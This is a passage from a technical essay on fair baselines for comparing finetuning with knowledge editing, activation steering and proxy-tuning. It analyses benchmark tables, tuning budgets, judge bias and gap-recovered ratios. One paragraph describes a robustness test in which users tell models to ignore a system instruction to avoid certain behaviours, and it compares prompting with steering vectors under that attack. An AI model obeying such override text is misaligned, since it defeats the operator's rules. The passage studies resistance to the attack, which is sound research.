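On zsRE, the same recipe scored 62.0 against MEMIT's 50.8, but this lead is misleading. Accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from the unmodified model's 27.0% to 35.6%, probably because training on thousands of similar questions made the model better at answering them. That improvement may be welcome, but an edit is supposed to leave other facts unchanged. If accuracy on the unrelated questions were capped at 27.0%, finetuning's overall score would be about 52.3, only 1.5 points ahead of MEMIT.

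Finetuning also damaged the model's writing. Fluency fell to 352, and text about the edited subjects had little in common with reference texts about their new properties (a similarity of 5.2, against 40.1 for MEMIT). Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data brought fluency back to 609 but lowered the overall score by 1.7 points. Similarity rose only to 29.2, so MEMIT kept an advantage in free text.

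### Returning to earlier edits

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a different fault in the code behind existing baselines. Because edits are supposed to arrive one by one, researchers had trained the model on each fact until it was memorized and never returned to it. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary finetuning goes through the whole dataset several times, which they call breadth-first.

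They compared breadth-first and depth-first training on 1,000 edits, with everything else fixed and one fact per update. For the FT-M baseline, which trains an MLP on the whole answer, breadth-first training raised efficacy on zsRE from 75.3% to 99.7% with Llama-3-8B, from 41.1% to 100% with Mistral-7B, and from 58.7% to 99.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Depth-first training did worse because later edits overwrote earlier ones. By the end of depth-first training, Llama retained 96% of the last fifth of the edits but only 51% of the first fifth.

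Even with breadth-first training, FT-L, the version with limited weight changes, stayed at or near zero because the implementation used trained only on the last token of each answer. Breadth-first training also did not eliminate the damage to general ability, which Yang and colleagues measured as average accuracy on five standard benchmarks. Llama's average fell from 57.3 before editing to 39.3 after FT-M with breadth-first training. Training on batches of several facts reduced this loss substantially.

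Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines repeated passes, batches and a single trained layer or matrix. It was more effective than six editors in all nine combinations of model and dataset at 3,000 edits, by an average of 33.7 points over the runner-up. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on zsRE, with a fully finetuned model from a separate experiment in the same paper:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | General ability | Seconds per edit |
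|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |
| Full finetuning | 98.5 | 87.6 | 40.4 | 0.21 |

AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT-style updates to directions that leave a sample of existing knowledge unchanged. RLEdit trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them with simple linear algebra.

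Full finetuning had the highest paraphrase score in all nine combinations, so it is the natural reference for how far an edit can generalize, but Yang and colleagues reject it as too destructive. Their objection fits the results for Llama and especially Mistral, whose general ability fell from 44.8 to between 15.6 and 18.2. Qwen lost at most five points, and none on zsRE. This difference suggests that the training settings suited Qwen better than the other two models. A lower learning rate might have done less damage to Llama and Mistral.

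This time the editors may have been the ones that were poorly tuned. AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE was 64.5% with Llama but 3.3% with Mistral and 2.7% with Qwen. Yang and colleagues tuned the editors' batch sizes and otherwise kept the official settings, but they chose where to apply their own method separately for each model, from 160 candidate locations for Llama. This difference in tuning probably explains some of the 33.7-point lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because RLEdit and UltraEdit were more stable and still fell well short.

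Small implementation details also affected the results. On CounterFact with Llama, LocFT-BF scored 33.2% on paraphrases, behind MEMIT's 48.5%. Adding five randomly prefixed prompts per edit, as MEMIT does, raised LocFT-BF's score to 50.9%. Running the method in another software library, without the added prompts, raised it from 33.2% to 71.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this gain to low-level differences such as how the loss is averaged.

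### Three ways to score an answer

CounterFact's original test is lenient. "Medicine" only has to be more probable than "physics", even if the model would actually write something else.

A stricter test checks the answer token by token, usually with *teacher forcing*. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the prompt and reads all the model's predictions from a single pass. Suppose the new answer is "New York City" and the model would have started with "Los". Its input still includes "New" when it predicts the second token, so it may well get "York" and "City" right.

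In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake usually spoils the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by a team that overlaps with Yang's, compared free generation with teacher forcing on the same edits. Every method scored lower under free generation, and the weakest methods dropped the most.

Unlike the 2022 papers and the 2024 re-test, the 2025 re-test used free generation. This probably explains part of why MEMIT fell from level with finetuning in 2024 to far behind it in 2025, although the models and the number of edits also changed. The 2024 result is also open to doubt, because Gangadhar and Stratos say they studied only the classification side of editing, and a model with a fluency of 352 might do badly if it had to write out its answers.

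### Cost and damage

Knowledge editing is meant partly to save time and compute. On GPT-J, however, ROME and MEMIT were slower than the original finetuning baseline, taking about 4.4 and 2.7 seconds per edit compared with 0.17. The improved finetuning of 2024 needed more compute than that baseline. It took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs for 10,000 edits, or roughly six to seven GPU-seconds per edit. UltraEdit was faster than LocFT-BF in all nine of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

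The case for editing methods is stronger when facts arrive one at a time, because breadth-first training has to keep all earlier edits and train on them again. Yang and colleagues propose retraining on the accumulated set, either after every new fact or after a small batch of them, and call both options highly feasible. At 0.27 seconds per fact, a run on 3,000 facts takes under 14 minutes. If training time grows in proportion to the set, retraining after each of the 3,000 facts would take about two weeks. Retraining after every hundred would take about three and a half hours, which is less than the ten hours AlphaEdit needed.

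In their 2025 re-test, Yang and colleagues measured damage with general benchmarks instead of the neighbourhood test, whose score had originally counted against finetuning. Scores on general benchmarks can stay the same even if editing one physicist's profession to "doctor" makes the model call other physicists doctors too. The best evidence on neighbouring facts is still the 2024 result, in which finetuning scored 72.0 and MEMIT 73.7.

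Editing methods also have side effects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one fact at a time and found that neighbourhood scores declined steadily with both, though MEMIT lost almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than ROME. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that editors with efficacy above 90 on the usual datasets show clear weaknesses on a broader test of knowledge related to the edit.

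### How much of the lead was the method's

For single edits on CounterFact, ROME led the stronger finetuning baseline by 22.3 points. Training the baseline better cut this lead by 16.2 points, leaving about a quarter of it. For 10,000 edits, better training eliminated MEMIT's 18.2-point lead. By this measure, most of the editing methods' early advantage came from the finetuning baselines being poorly trained.

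This estimate somewhat favours finetuning, which used the unedited facts from the same dataset as the neighbourhood prompts, while ROME and MEMIT did not. Gangadhar and Stratos did give such facts to another editor, and its overall score stayed at 91.2. But that editor already identifies edited subjects by name, so it had little to gain from the facts, and the test does not show how MEMIT would have performed with the same data.

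Later papers have applied these findings unevenly. *EvoEdit* (2025) includes a baseline that trains all parameters and reports the best result from several settings. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which edits long passages, found a finetuning-based editor already strong before adding its own improvement. *ALOE* (2026) compares its method with five established editors but no finetuned model. The finetuning baseline in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) trains a new rank-8 LoRA at each editing step and merges it into the model before the next step, much like the depth-first procedure that overwrote earlier edits in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The paper reports that most baselines struggle at 6,000 edits, but this procedure alone could explain why finetuning does.

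## Giving both sides the same data, tuning and judge

Knowledge editing looked far better than finetuning as long as only the editors had prefixed prompts and protection for nearby facts. Steering studies have even more to equalize, because a steering vector has settings that a finetuned model lacks, above all a strength that the experimenter can still change after training. Some differences are unavoidable, since a prompt, for example, needs no training data. Where the two sides cannot be equal, a write-up should state what each of them had. These are the conditions to match or declare:

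- Both sides learn from the same examples, and from the same number of them.
- If one side sees examples without the behaviour, so does the other.
- The same person or model labels the examples for both sides.
- Each side gets the same number of tuning runs, over a range of settings that suits it, and the same score decides between them.
- The experimenter chooses the steering strength on prompts outside the test, and says whether one value serves every behaviour.
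- The choice of layer follows the same rule, and every layer tried counts towards the tuning budget.
- Each method produces the same number of responses, with the same maximum length and sampling temperature.
- The same judge rates all responses on the same criteria.
- Every method faces the same test prompts, and the write-up says how these differ from the training prompts.

Even the first condition, the same data, is hard to check across papers. Most researchers build their own training examples from templates, handwritten contrasts or model-written text. *RepBench* (2026) points out that this makes results difficult to compare.

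### A worked example

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, meets many of these conditions but not others. The task is to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated instruction. For example, if the concept is "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects" and the instruction is to explain fixed assets in finance, a good response explains fixed assets but might compare them to a protein structure.

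The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's activations into many directions, each active on few tokens. Each concept is a language model's description of what activates one of these directions. The benchmark has a separate list of 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them responses that express the concept and half ordinary responses.

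A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a vector that makes the model ignore the instruction and write only about enzymes gets no credit. For methods with an adjustable strength, the model answers ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. For each concept, the strength that scores best on five of the instructions is then tested on the other five.

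These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 |

LoReFT is the standard low-rank form of ReFT, and ReFT-r1 is a version that learns a single direction at one layer. Difference-in-means is a computed steering vector. The last method steers with the direction the SAE found for the concept.

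ReFT-r1 matches full finetuning's score at layer 10 and reaches 71% of it at layer 20. The 71% overstates ReFT-r1's relative effect, because an unmodified model scores above zero. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an unsteered score of 0.169 for a Gemma model on 50 concepts. Subtracting that baseline from both scores lowers the 71% to 62%, and the SAE directions then appear to have had almost no effect.

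The two columns use different concepts as well as different layers. Prompting and full finetuning have no steering layer, so only the concepts, or chance, can explain why their scores differ between columns. Both scored higher in the second column, as did LoReFT and LoRA, which act on several layers at once, so the second set of concepts is probably no harder than the first. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means each scored about 0.12 lower in the second column, most likely because of the layer.

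The finetuning scores are the least certain in the table, because *AxBench* reports full finetuning only for the smaller model and for only 20 concepts. If the concepts' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a mean over 20 concepts has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.02 for 500 concepts. Prompting leads finetuning by 0.061 in one column and 0.017 in the other, which could be due to chance. The 20 concepts may also be easier or harder than the rest. Scoring every method on those 20 alone would have removed this doubt.

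### Examples without the behaviour

Full finetuning also learned only from the positive examples, the 72 responses per concept that express the concept. Difference-in-means needs both these and ordinary responses, which don't express it. Adding the ordinary responses to the finetuning data would not make the comparison equal, because imitating them would teach the model to leave the concept out.

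A preference objective can use both kinds. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, pair each steered response $y^c$ with an ordinary response $y$ to the same instruction $x$. Their method, RePS, trains the intervention to increase

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y \mid x),$$

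where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The weight $\beta$ grows when the unmodified model finds the steered response unlikely. A second term rewards the opposite preference when the model runs with the concept's direction removed from its activations, so one vector learns to add a concept and to suppress it.

On Gemma-2-2B, this objective raised the score of a steering vector from 0.663 to 0.756 at layer 10 and from 0.568 to 0.606 at layer 20. LoRA gained about as much, from 0.710 to 0.798 and from 0.723 to 0.793, but LoReFT hardly changed. So part of the benefit comes from the paired data and the objective rather than from the type of intervention. Full finetuning might benefit from them too, but Wu and colleagues did not include it. If a RePS vector is compared with a model finetuned only on positive examples, the two differ in their training objective as well as in where they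 intervene.

### Equal budgets and suitable ranges

*AxBench* chose the settings of its vector methods by how well they detect concepts in text, and those of its finetuning methods by how well they steer. This favours finetuning, because a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at steering the model towards it.

Tuning can greatly change how well a vector steers. The benchmark's simplest trained vector scored 0.072 at layer 10, below an unmodified model. Wu and colleagues reached 0.663 with the same kind of vector and the same imitation objective. They searched over 72 runs. They also varied the vector's strength at random during training instead of fixing it at 1, which made results much more consistent across settings. From the first score alone, a reader could have concluded that a single trained vector cannot steer.

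Every method in their study had the same number of runs, but that does not guarantee equally good tuning. On the Gemma-2 models, the grid contained the same two learning rates, 0.04 and 0.08, for vectors, LoRA and LoReFT. The lower rate is forty times the highest one selected in the search across LoRA ranks described earlier, though that search used a different task. After tuning on this grid, LoRA scored 0.578 with Gemma-2-9B, below the 0.602 in the original benchmark. For LoRA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues searched much lower rates and selected 0.005 for one objective and 0.001 for the other. They acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might better show what LoRA and LoReFT can do.

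The data used for tuning can also favour one side. To save computation, Wu and colleagues tuned on three concepts chosen from ten. They made the choice by training RePS vectors and keeping the concepts whose scores best tracked the average. That is sensible for RePS vectors, but the concepts may be less representative for LoRA.

### Choosing the strength and the layer

Picking the best of 14 strengths and reporting its score on the same responses would inflate that score, just as choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflates the reference's score. The bias can be large with only five responses per strength. If four strengths work equally well and scores on single responses vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7, the best of the four will score about 0.32 too high, which is more than half of ReFT-r1's score at layer 20. Testing the chosen strength on the other five instructions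 removes this bias.

Another asymmetry remains after the split. Experimenters choose a vector's setting separately for each concept, using instructions like those in the test, but they normally use a finetuned model as it comes out of training. They could give finetuning the same help by saving several checkpoints for each concept and choosing among them using the same five instructions.

Not all papers that use the benchmark choose strength this way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the best score averaged over all concepts, so one strength has to work for all of them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) picks one of 20 strengths separately for each SAE direction. It scores prompting by its average over the same 20 instructions, since a prompt has no strength to select. This comparison is fair only if the paper tests the chosen strength on new instructions. *FaithSteer-BENCH*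 (2026) is the strictest and tests steering at one fixed setting across all scenarios, as a deployed product would require.

Choosing a strength for each concept also takes hundreds of responses per vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the strength together with the direction. For a vector of length $n$, their analysis suggests a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ for the strength and to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the direction, so that neither dominates the update. The experimenter tunes these settings once per layer, before training, as for finetuning.

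A study can also count only the steering strengths whose outputs meet a minimum quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tried this on the benchmark with the judge's fluency and instruction ratings. A minimum of 1.0 changed little, but above 1.2 the methods with the strongest effects lost the most. At 1.5, one method's gain over the unsteered model appeared to rise from 96% to 119%, but only because concepts it handled poorly had dropped out. A comparison that uses such a threshold therefore needs the same set of concepts for every method.

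The choice of layer can matter as much as the training objective. On Gemma-2-9B, a RePS vector scored 0.892 at layer 20 and 0.624 at layer 31. The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both lists (1.075 and 1.072), so the concepts probably don't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues tried seven layers of each Gemma-3 model and also found drastic differences between them. A vector tested at a single arbitrary layer may score poorly because of the layer rather than because steering is weak. If the experimenter tries seven layers for steering, finetuning should get a search of similar size.

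### The judge and the test

GPT-4o-mini wrote the benchmark's training responses and also judges the results. Methods trained to imitate those responses may pick up a style that the judge scores highly, an advantage that prompting lacks. Wu and colleagues noticed that training without the token that marks the end of a response also led to high scores, perhaps because judge models give longer answers higher scores. Checking the behaviour with a program, where possible, avoids this kind of bias. For 20 rule-like concepts, such as writing everything in lowercase or including several telephone numbers, Wu and colleagues scored the concept with code and used the judge only for fluency and instruction following.

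The maximum response length also affects scores. The benchmark stops generation after 128 tokens. When Wu and colleagues prompted models from two Gemma families to express a concept, almost every model's score rose with the permitted length, and the average peaked at 768 tokens. They kept 128 for Gemma-2 and used 768 for Gemma-3, so scores for the two families are not comparable.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) makes a sound comparison between two methods even though its scores are not comparable with those from other studies. It trains a rank-8 LoRA and a lighter method called a shift adapter on Gemma-2-2B for 500 concepts. LoRA scores 0.914, against 0.641 in the original benchmark, but the paper's scores should not be read as leaderboard numbers, because responses stop after 64 tokens and each concept has its own test instructions. Both methods are tested under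 these same conditions, and the analysis takes the difference between them concept by concept, which removes the variation between easy and hard concepts. The shift adapter scores 0.047 lower than LoRA, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.072.

The test prompts can also favour one side. The benchmark divides its concepts into text, code and mathematics and draws training instructions to match, so a mathematical concept comes with school mathematics problems. The test instructions are general requests for every concept. Methods that learn from examples therefore have to generalise to a new kind of prompt, but a prompted model does not. Wu and colleagues found clearly different scores for the three groups and suspect that this mismatch is the cause. For Gemma-3, they replaced the training data with general instructions for every concept. The mismatch also affects a model finetuned on the original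 data, which may be one reason why it scored below prompting.

### Prompting as a second reference

The prompted score belongs next to the finetuned one, because an intervention's score as a share of the finetuned score does not show whether the intervention was worth building. ReFT-r1 matched full finetuning at layer 10, but asking for the concept in a prompt scored higher than either, without training or access to the model's activations.

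Comparing the finetuned reference with prompting also helps check its quality. If a prompt can produce a behaviour, the model already has the ability, so a finetuned model that does clearly worse has probably had poor data or training. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, while LoReFT, the best finetuning method in the benchmark, scored 0.777. A fully finetuned model that scored 0.777 would have been a poor ceiling for judging localized interventions.

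The prompt needs as much care as the training run. A language model wrote the prompts for *AxBench*, and the prompts in the later study by Wu and colleagues could include worked examples. A one-line instruction would be a weaker reference, and worked examples in a prompt are a kind of training data, so the write-up should include the prompt and name the person or model that wrote it.

Prompting is also hard to beat outside this benchmark. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on instruction following and on deciding whether to use a software tool, ask for missing information or decline. Prompting outperformed every steering baseline reported on three models, both in instruction following and in success at the next step of the task. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method produced the right first decision slightly more often than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but succeeded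 less often in the next step (16.25% against 24.5%).

But interventions can outperform prompting too. Wu and colleagues told models to avoid the 20 rule-like behaviours, then had users tell the models to ignore that instruction. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the suppression score was 0.427 when the instruction to avoid the behaviour came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after, compared with 0.870 for a RePS vector. The user's text can counteract a prompt but cannot switch off a vector. If the intervention is meant to resist such attacks, the test has to include them, and they should be applied to the finetuned reference as well.

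Prompting can even take the role of the target. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt, unlike an ordinary steering vector, shifts some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their replacement adds

$$\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

to each activation $h$. The direction is $z$, and the middle factor, which is never negative, sets the strength for each token. Training makes the resulting activations or responses resemble those under the prompt, optionally using only cases in which the prompt worked. This filter could allow the intervention to surpass the prompt it imitates.

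### Where the benchmark stands now

In the original results, no steering vector came near prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model. Later methods have narrowed or closed the gap:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, imitation objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
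| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – | – |

The first four rows come from Wu and colleagues, whose results for the two largest models cover only 100 concepts. On the smallest model, some trained interventions now score higher than prompting. On the larger ones, RePS vectors reach only 82% to 83% of the prompted score. LoReFT scores far lower, possibly because of the learning rates.

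*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) matched prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model by training a second network to generate the steering vectors. This network starts as a copy of the steered model without its last layers. It takes a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the prompt, and outputs a vector for that combination. A version given only the description produces one fixed vector per concept. It scored 0.512 on Gemma-2-2B, about the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509, so the gain on that model comes from fitting the vector to the prompt.

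Sun and colleagues trained their network on about 16,000 concepts with 72 prompts each, or roughly 1.15 million examples, whereas the finetuned model in their table was trained on 72 examples of a single concept. For concepts absent from training, the network scored 0.608 and 0.934 on the two models, while prompting scored higher, at 0.762 and 1.091. A reference with matching data would be a single model finetuned on all 1.15 million examples, with the concept's description in its input.

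The 2026 papers claim further progress. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their interventions "compare favorably to prompting" on the benchmark. Bao and colleagues' method, which steers only a few prompt tokens, outperforms vectors that act on every token. *Steering LLMs?* argues that even SAE directions can outperform simple baselines, the reverse of the 2025 result.

The finetuned reference has had much less attention than the interventions. Sun and colleagues reuse the 2025 score of 0.714, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* uses LoRA as the stronger method. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained new finetuned models for their comparison of 23 methods, but again for only 20 concepts. The gains from retuning LoRA give a rough idea of how much the reference might rise. With the imitation objective unchanged, LoRA's score rose from 0.637 to 0.710 on one list of concepts and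 from 0.641 to 0.723 on the other. If full finetuning gained as much, it would score about 0.71 and 0.80. The RePS vector would still be ahead at layer 10, but at layer 20 it would trail by 0.19, and HyperSteer would fall from slightly above the reference to slightly below it.

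## Scoring the gap

With $S_0$ for the floor, $S_I$ for the intervention's score and $S_R$ for the reference's score, the gap recovered is

$$G = \frac{S_I - S_0}{S_R - S_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - G = \frac{S_R - S_I}{S_R - S_0}.$$

In the second form, the floor appears only in the denominator. Raising the floor doesn't change the shortfall $S_R - S_I$, but it makes that shortfall a larger share of the finetuning gain.

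### Trained vectors and full reinforcement learning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on mathematics problems in three ways: changing all the weights, training a rank-4 LoRA, and training only a steering vector at the end of each layer. The reward was 1 if an answer was correct and inside a LaTeX box, and 0 otherwise. Each test score is the average reward over eight sampled answers to each of 500 problems.

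The table shows the runs that used the same dataset for training and testing. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems and MATH contains harder ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Model | Floor | Vectors | LoRA | Full | Vectors, gap recovered | LoRA, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 | 94% | 97% |
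| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 | 88% | 98% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 | 92% | 97% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 | 100% | 91% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 44.48 | 116% | 121% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 70.44 | 88% | 97% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 27.39 | 80% | 88% |
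| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 52.39 | 92% | 90% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, for example, the vectors gained 50.63 points and full training gained 57.23, so the vectors recovered 88% of the gap.

A value above 100%, as for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, means the reference was not a ceiling. Full training could have reached LoRA's score of 53.68, but the run scored only 44.48. With LoRA's score as the reference, the vectors recovered 96% of the gap instead of 116%. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer numbers acts as regularization. They also acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the full run may also have been poorly tuned.

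Training data can push the ratio above 100% too. When Sinii and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, the vectors scored 22.81 and the fully trained model scored 16.86, so the vectors recovered 137% of the gap. The model fully trained on MATH scored 27.39, and the same vectors recovered 83% of the gap to that model.

### How the floor changes the result

Qwen2.5-1.5B's floor of 0.63% on GSM8K says little about its arithmetic. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model 68.5% with four worked examples in the prompt. The missing box is probably the main reason for the difference, since a correct answer without one earns nothing. With 68.5 as the floor, the gap recovered by steering falls from 94% to 51%:

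$$\frac{73.84 - 68.5}{78.91 - 68.5} = \frac{5.34}{10.41} \approx 0.51.$$

The shortfall is 5.07 points in both cases. It is 6% of the finetuning gain measured from the low floor and 49% of the gain measured from the high floor. The share of the gain that LoRA recovers falls from 97% to 77%.

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives few-shot scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Venhoff and colleagues provide another set of floors for all three models, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) and a judge model that decides whether the answer is right. The next table keeps the steered and fully trained scores from Sinii and colleagues and changes only the floor. Each cell gives the floor and the resulting gap recovered.

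| Test | Model | Boxed-answer floor | Judged floor | Few-shot floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63: 94% | 51.9: 81% | 68.5: 51% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26: 88% | 74.0: 47% | 76.8: 32% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08: 92% | 45.6: 80% | 56.7: 69% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51: 116% | 39.1: 228% | 35.0: 173% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73: 88% | 66.5: −31% | 49.8: 75% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76: 80% | 32.3: no gap | 20.3: 25% |

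The last two columns combine scores from different prompts, decoding methods and graders, so they are not corrected results. They do show how much the percentage depends on the floor, which many readers will not check. A higher floor lowers values below 100% and raises values above it. In one cell the steered model scores below the floor, so the ratio is negative. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, even the fully trained model scores below the judged floor, so there is no finetuning gain to recover. The formula still gives 209% because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

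The right floor depends on the claim. A developer who will use the model with exactly this prompt, and a program that reads only boxed answers, can use the low floor, because learning the format is part of the benefit. The low floor is misleading as evidence about mathematical ability. Full training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score by 78.3 points, and 67.9 of those only bring it to the level that four worked examples already reach. (Whether this means the ability was in the model all along is a separate question.)

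A good way to separate format from ability is to run the unmodified model twice on the same test items with the same grader, once with the plain prompt and once with worked examples. Rescoring every model's answers without requiring a boxed answer would also help. If the share of the gap recovered is 94% measured from one floor and 51% from the other, the write-up should report both.

### Decoding-time methods

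Studies of decoding-time methods also report a share of the gap closed. An early example is *proxy-tuning*, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used to imitate the finetuning of a large model by finetuning a small one. At each step, three models read the text so far: the large untuned model $M$, the small tuned model $M^+$ and the small untuned model $M^-$. Each gives every possible next token a score $s$, called a logit. The method adds the small models' difference to the large model's logits and converts the sum into probabilities:

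$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_M + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\right).$$

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning Llama-2-70B with a pair of 7B models closed 88.1% of the gap to Meta's own 70B chat model. This figure averages five measurements that differ widely. The second percentage column uses the tuned 7B model as the floor instead, and both columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed, from untuned 70B | Gap closed, from tuned 7B |
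|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (toxic outputs, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | no gap |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | no gap |

The published scores average 87.3%, slightly below the reported figure. Proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap on mathematics, and the 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA partly offsets this in the average. Capping that value at 100% would lower the average to 83%. On ToxiGen, the small tuned model already produces no toxic text, so a perfect score there does not show that combining the models adds anything.

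The tuned 7B model is a useful second baseline because proxy-tuning cannot run without it. A user could instead run that model alone, with much less compute. In the code experiments, this would often have been the better choice. On CodexEval, a test of writing Python functions, proxy-tuning closed 71% of the gap for Llama-2-13B, but its score of 65.7 was below the 68.9 of the 7B code model that guided it.

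In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, multiplying the difference between the small models by a strength that they kept at 1. They call the share of the gap recovered the "recovery rate". With a 14B pair guiding Qwen2.5-32B, MATH accuracy rose from 68.6 to 80.7, against 81.3 for the 32B model trained directly. This is a strong recovery rate, 95.3% of a 12.7-point gap. The tuned 14B model alone scores 78.2, so the combination scores 2.5 points higher than a model the user already had.

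Other rates in the same table are less informative because the gaps are small. On GSM8K, the untrained 32B model scores 93.1 and the trained one 95.7. The reported recovery of 84.6% is therefore 2.2 of 2.6 points, and a quarter-point change in the 2.2 would move the rate by about ten percentage points.

On AIME24, a competition test of 30 problems, the 14B model guided by a 7B pair scored 16.2%. The untrained model scored 6.7% and the fully trained one 14.4%, so the recovery rate was 123.4%. Ouyang and colleagues scored the untrained model on one greedy answer per problem, and the other two on 32 sampled answers. The untrained model therefore got only two problems right. One more correct answer would have raised the recovery rate to 141%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 116%.

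The mismatch in decoding also makes the floor hard to interpret. Sampling tends to hurt a base model, so a sampled floor would probably be lower, which would raise the rates below 100%. One published rate also doesn't match the scores beside it. On the Minerva test, the 32B model guided by a 1.5B pair went from 21.0 to 25.1, with a reference of 33.6. That is a recovery of 33%, but the table gives 84.1%. Readers can catch such an error only if the three scores appear next to the ratio.

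Finetuning can also lower a score. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), which includes proxy-tuning as a baseline, reports AbstainQA scores of 62.92 for the pretrained model, 44.38 for the aligned model and 26.40 for proxy-tuning. The formula gives proxy-tuning a gap recovered of 197%, although it had the lowest score of the three. An evaluator should check that the reference is above the floor before calculating the ratio.

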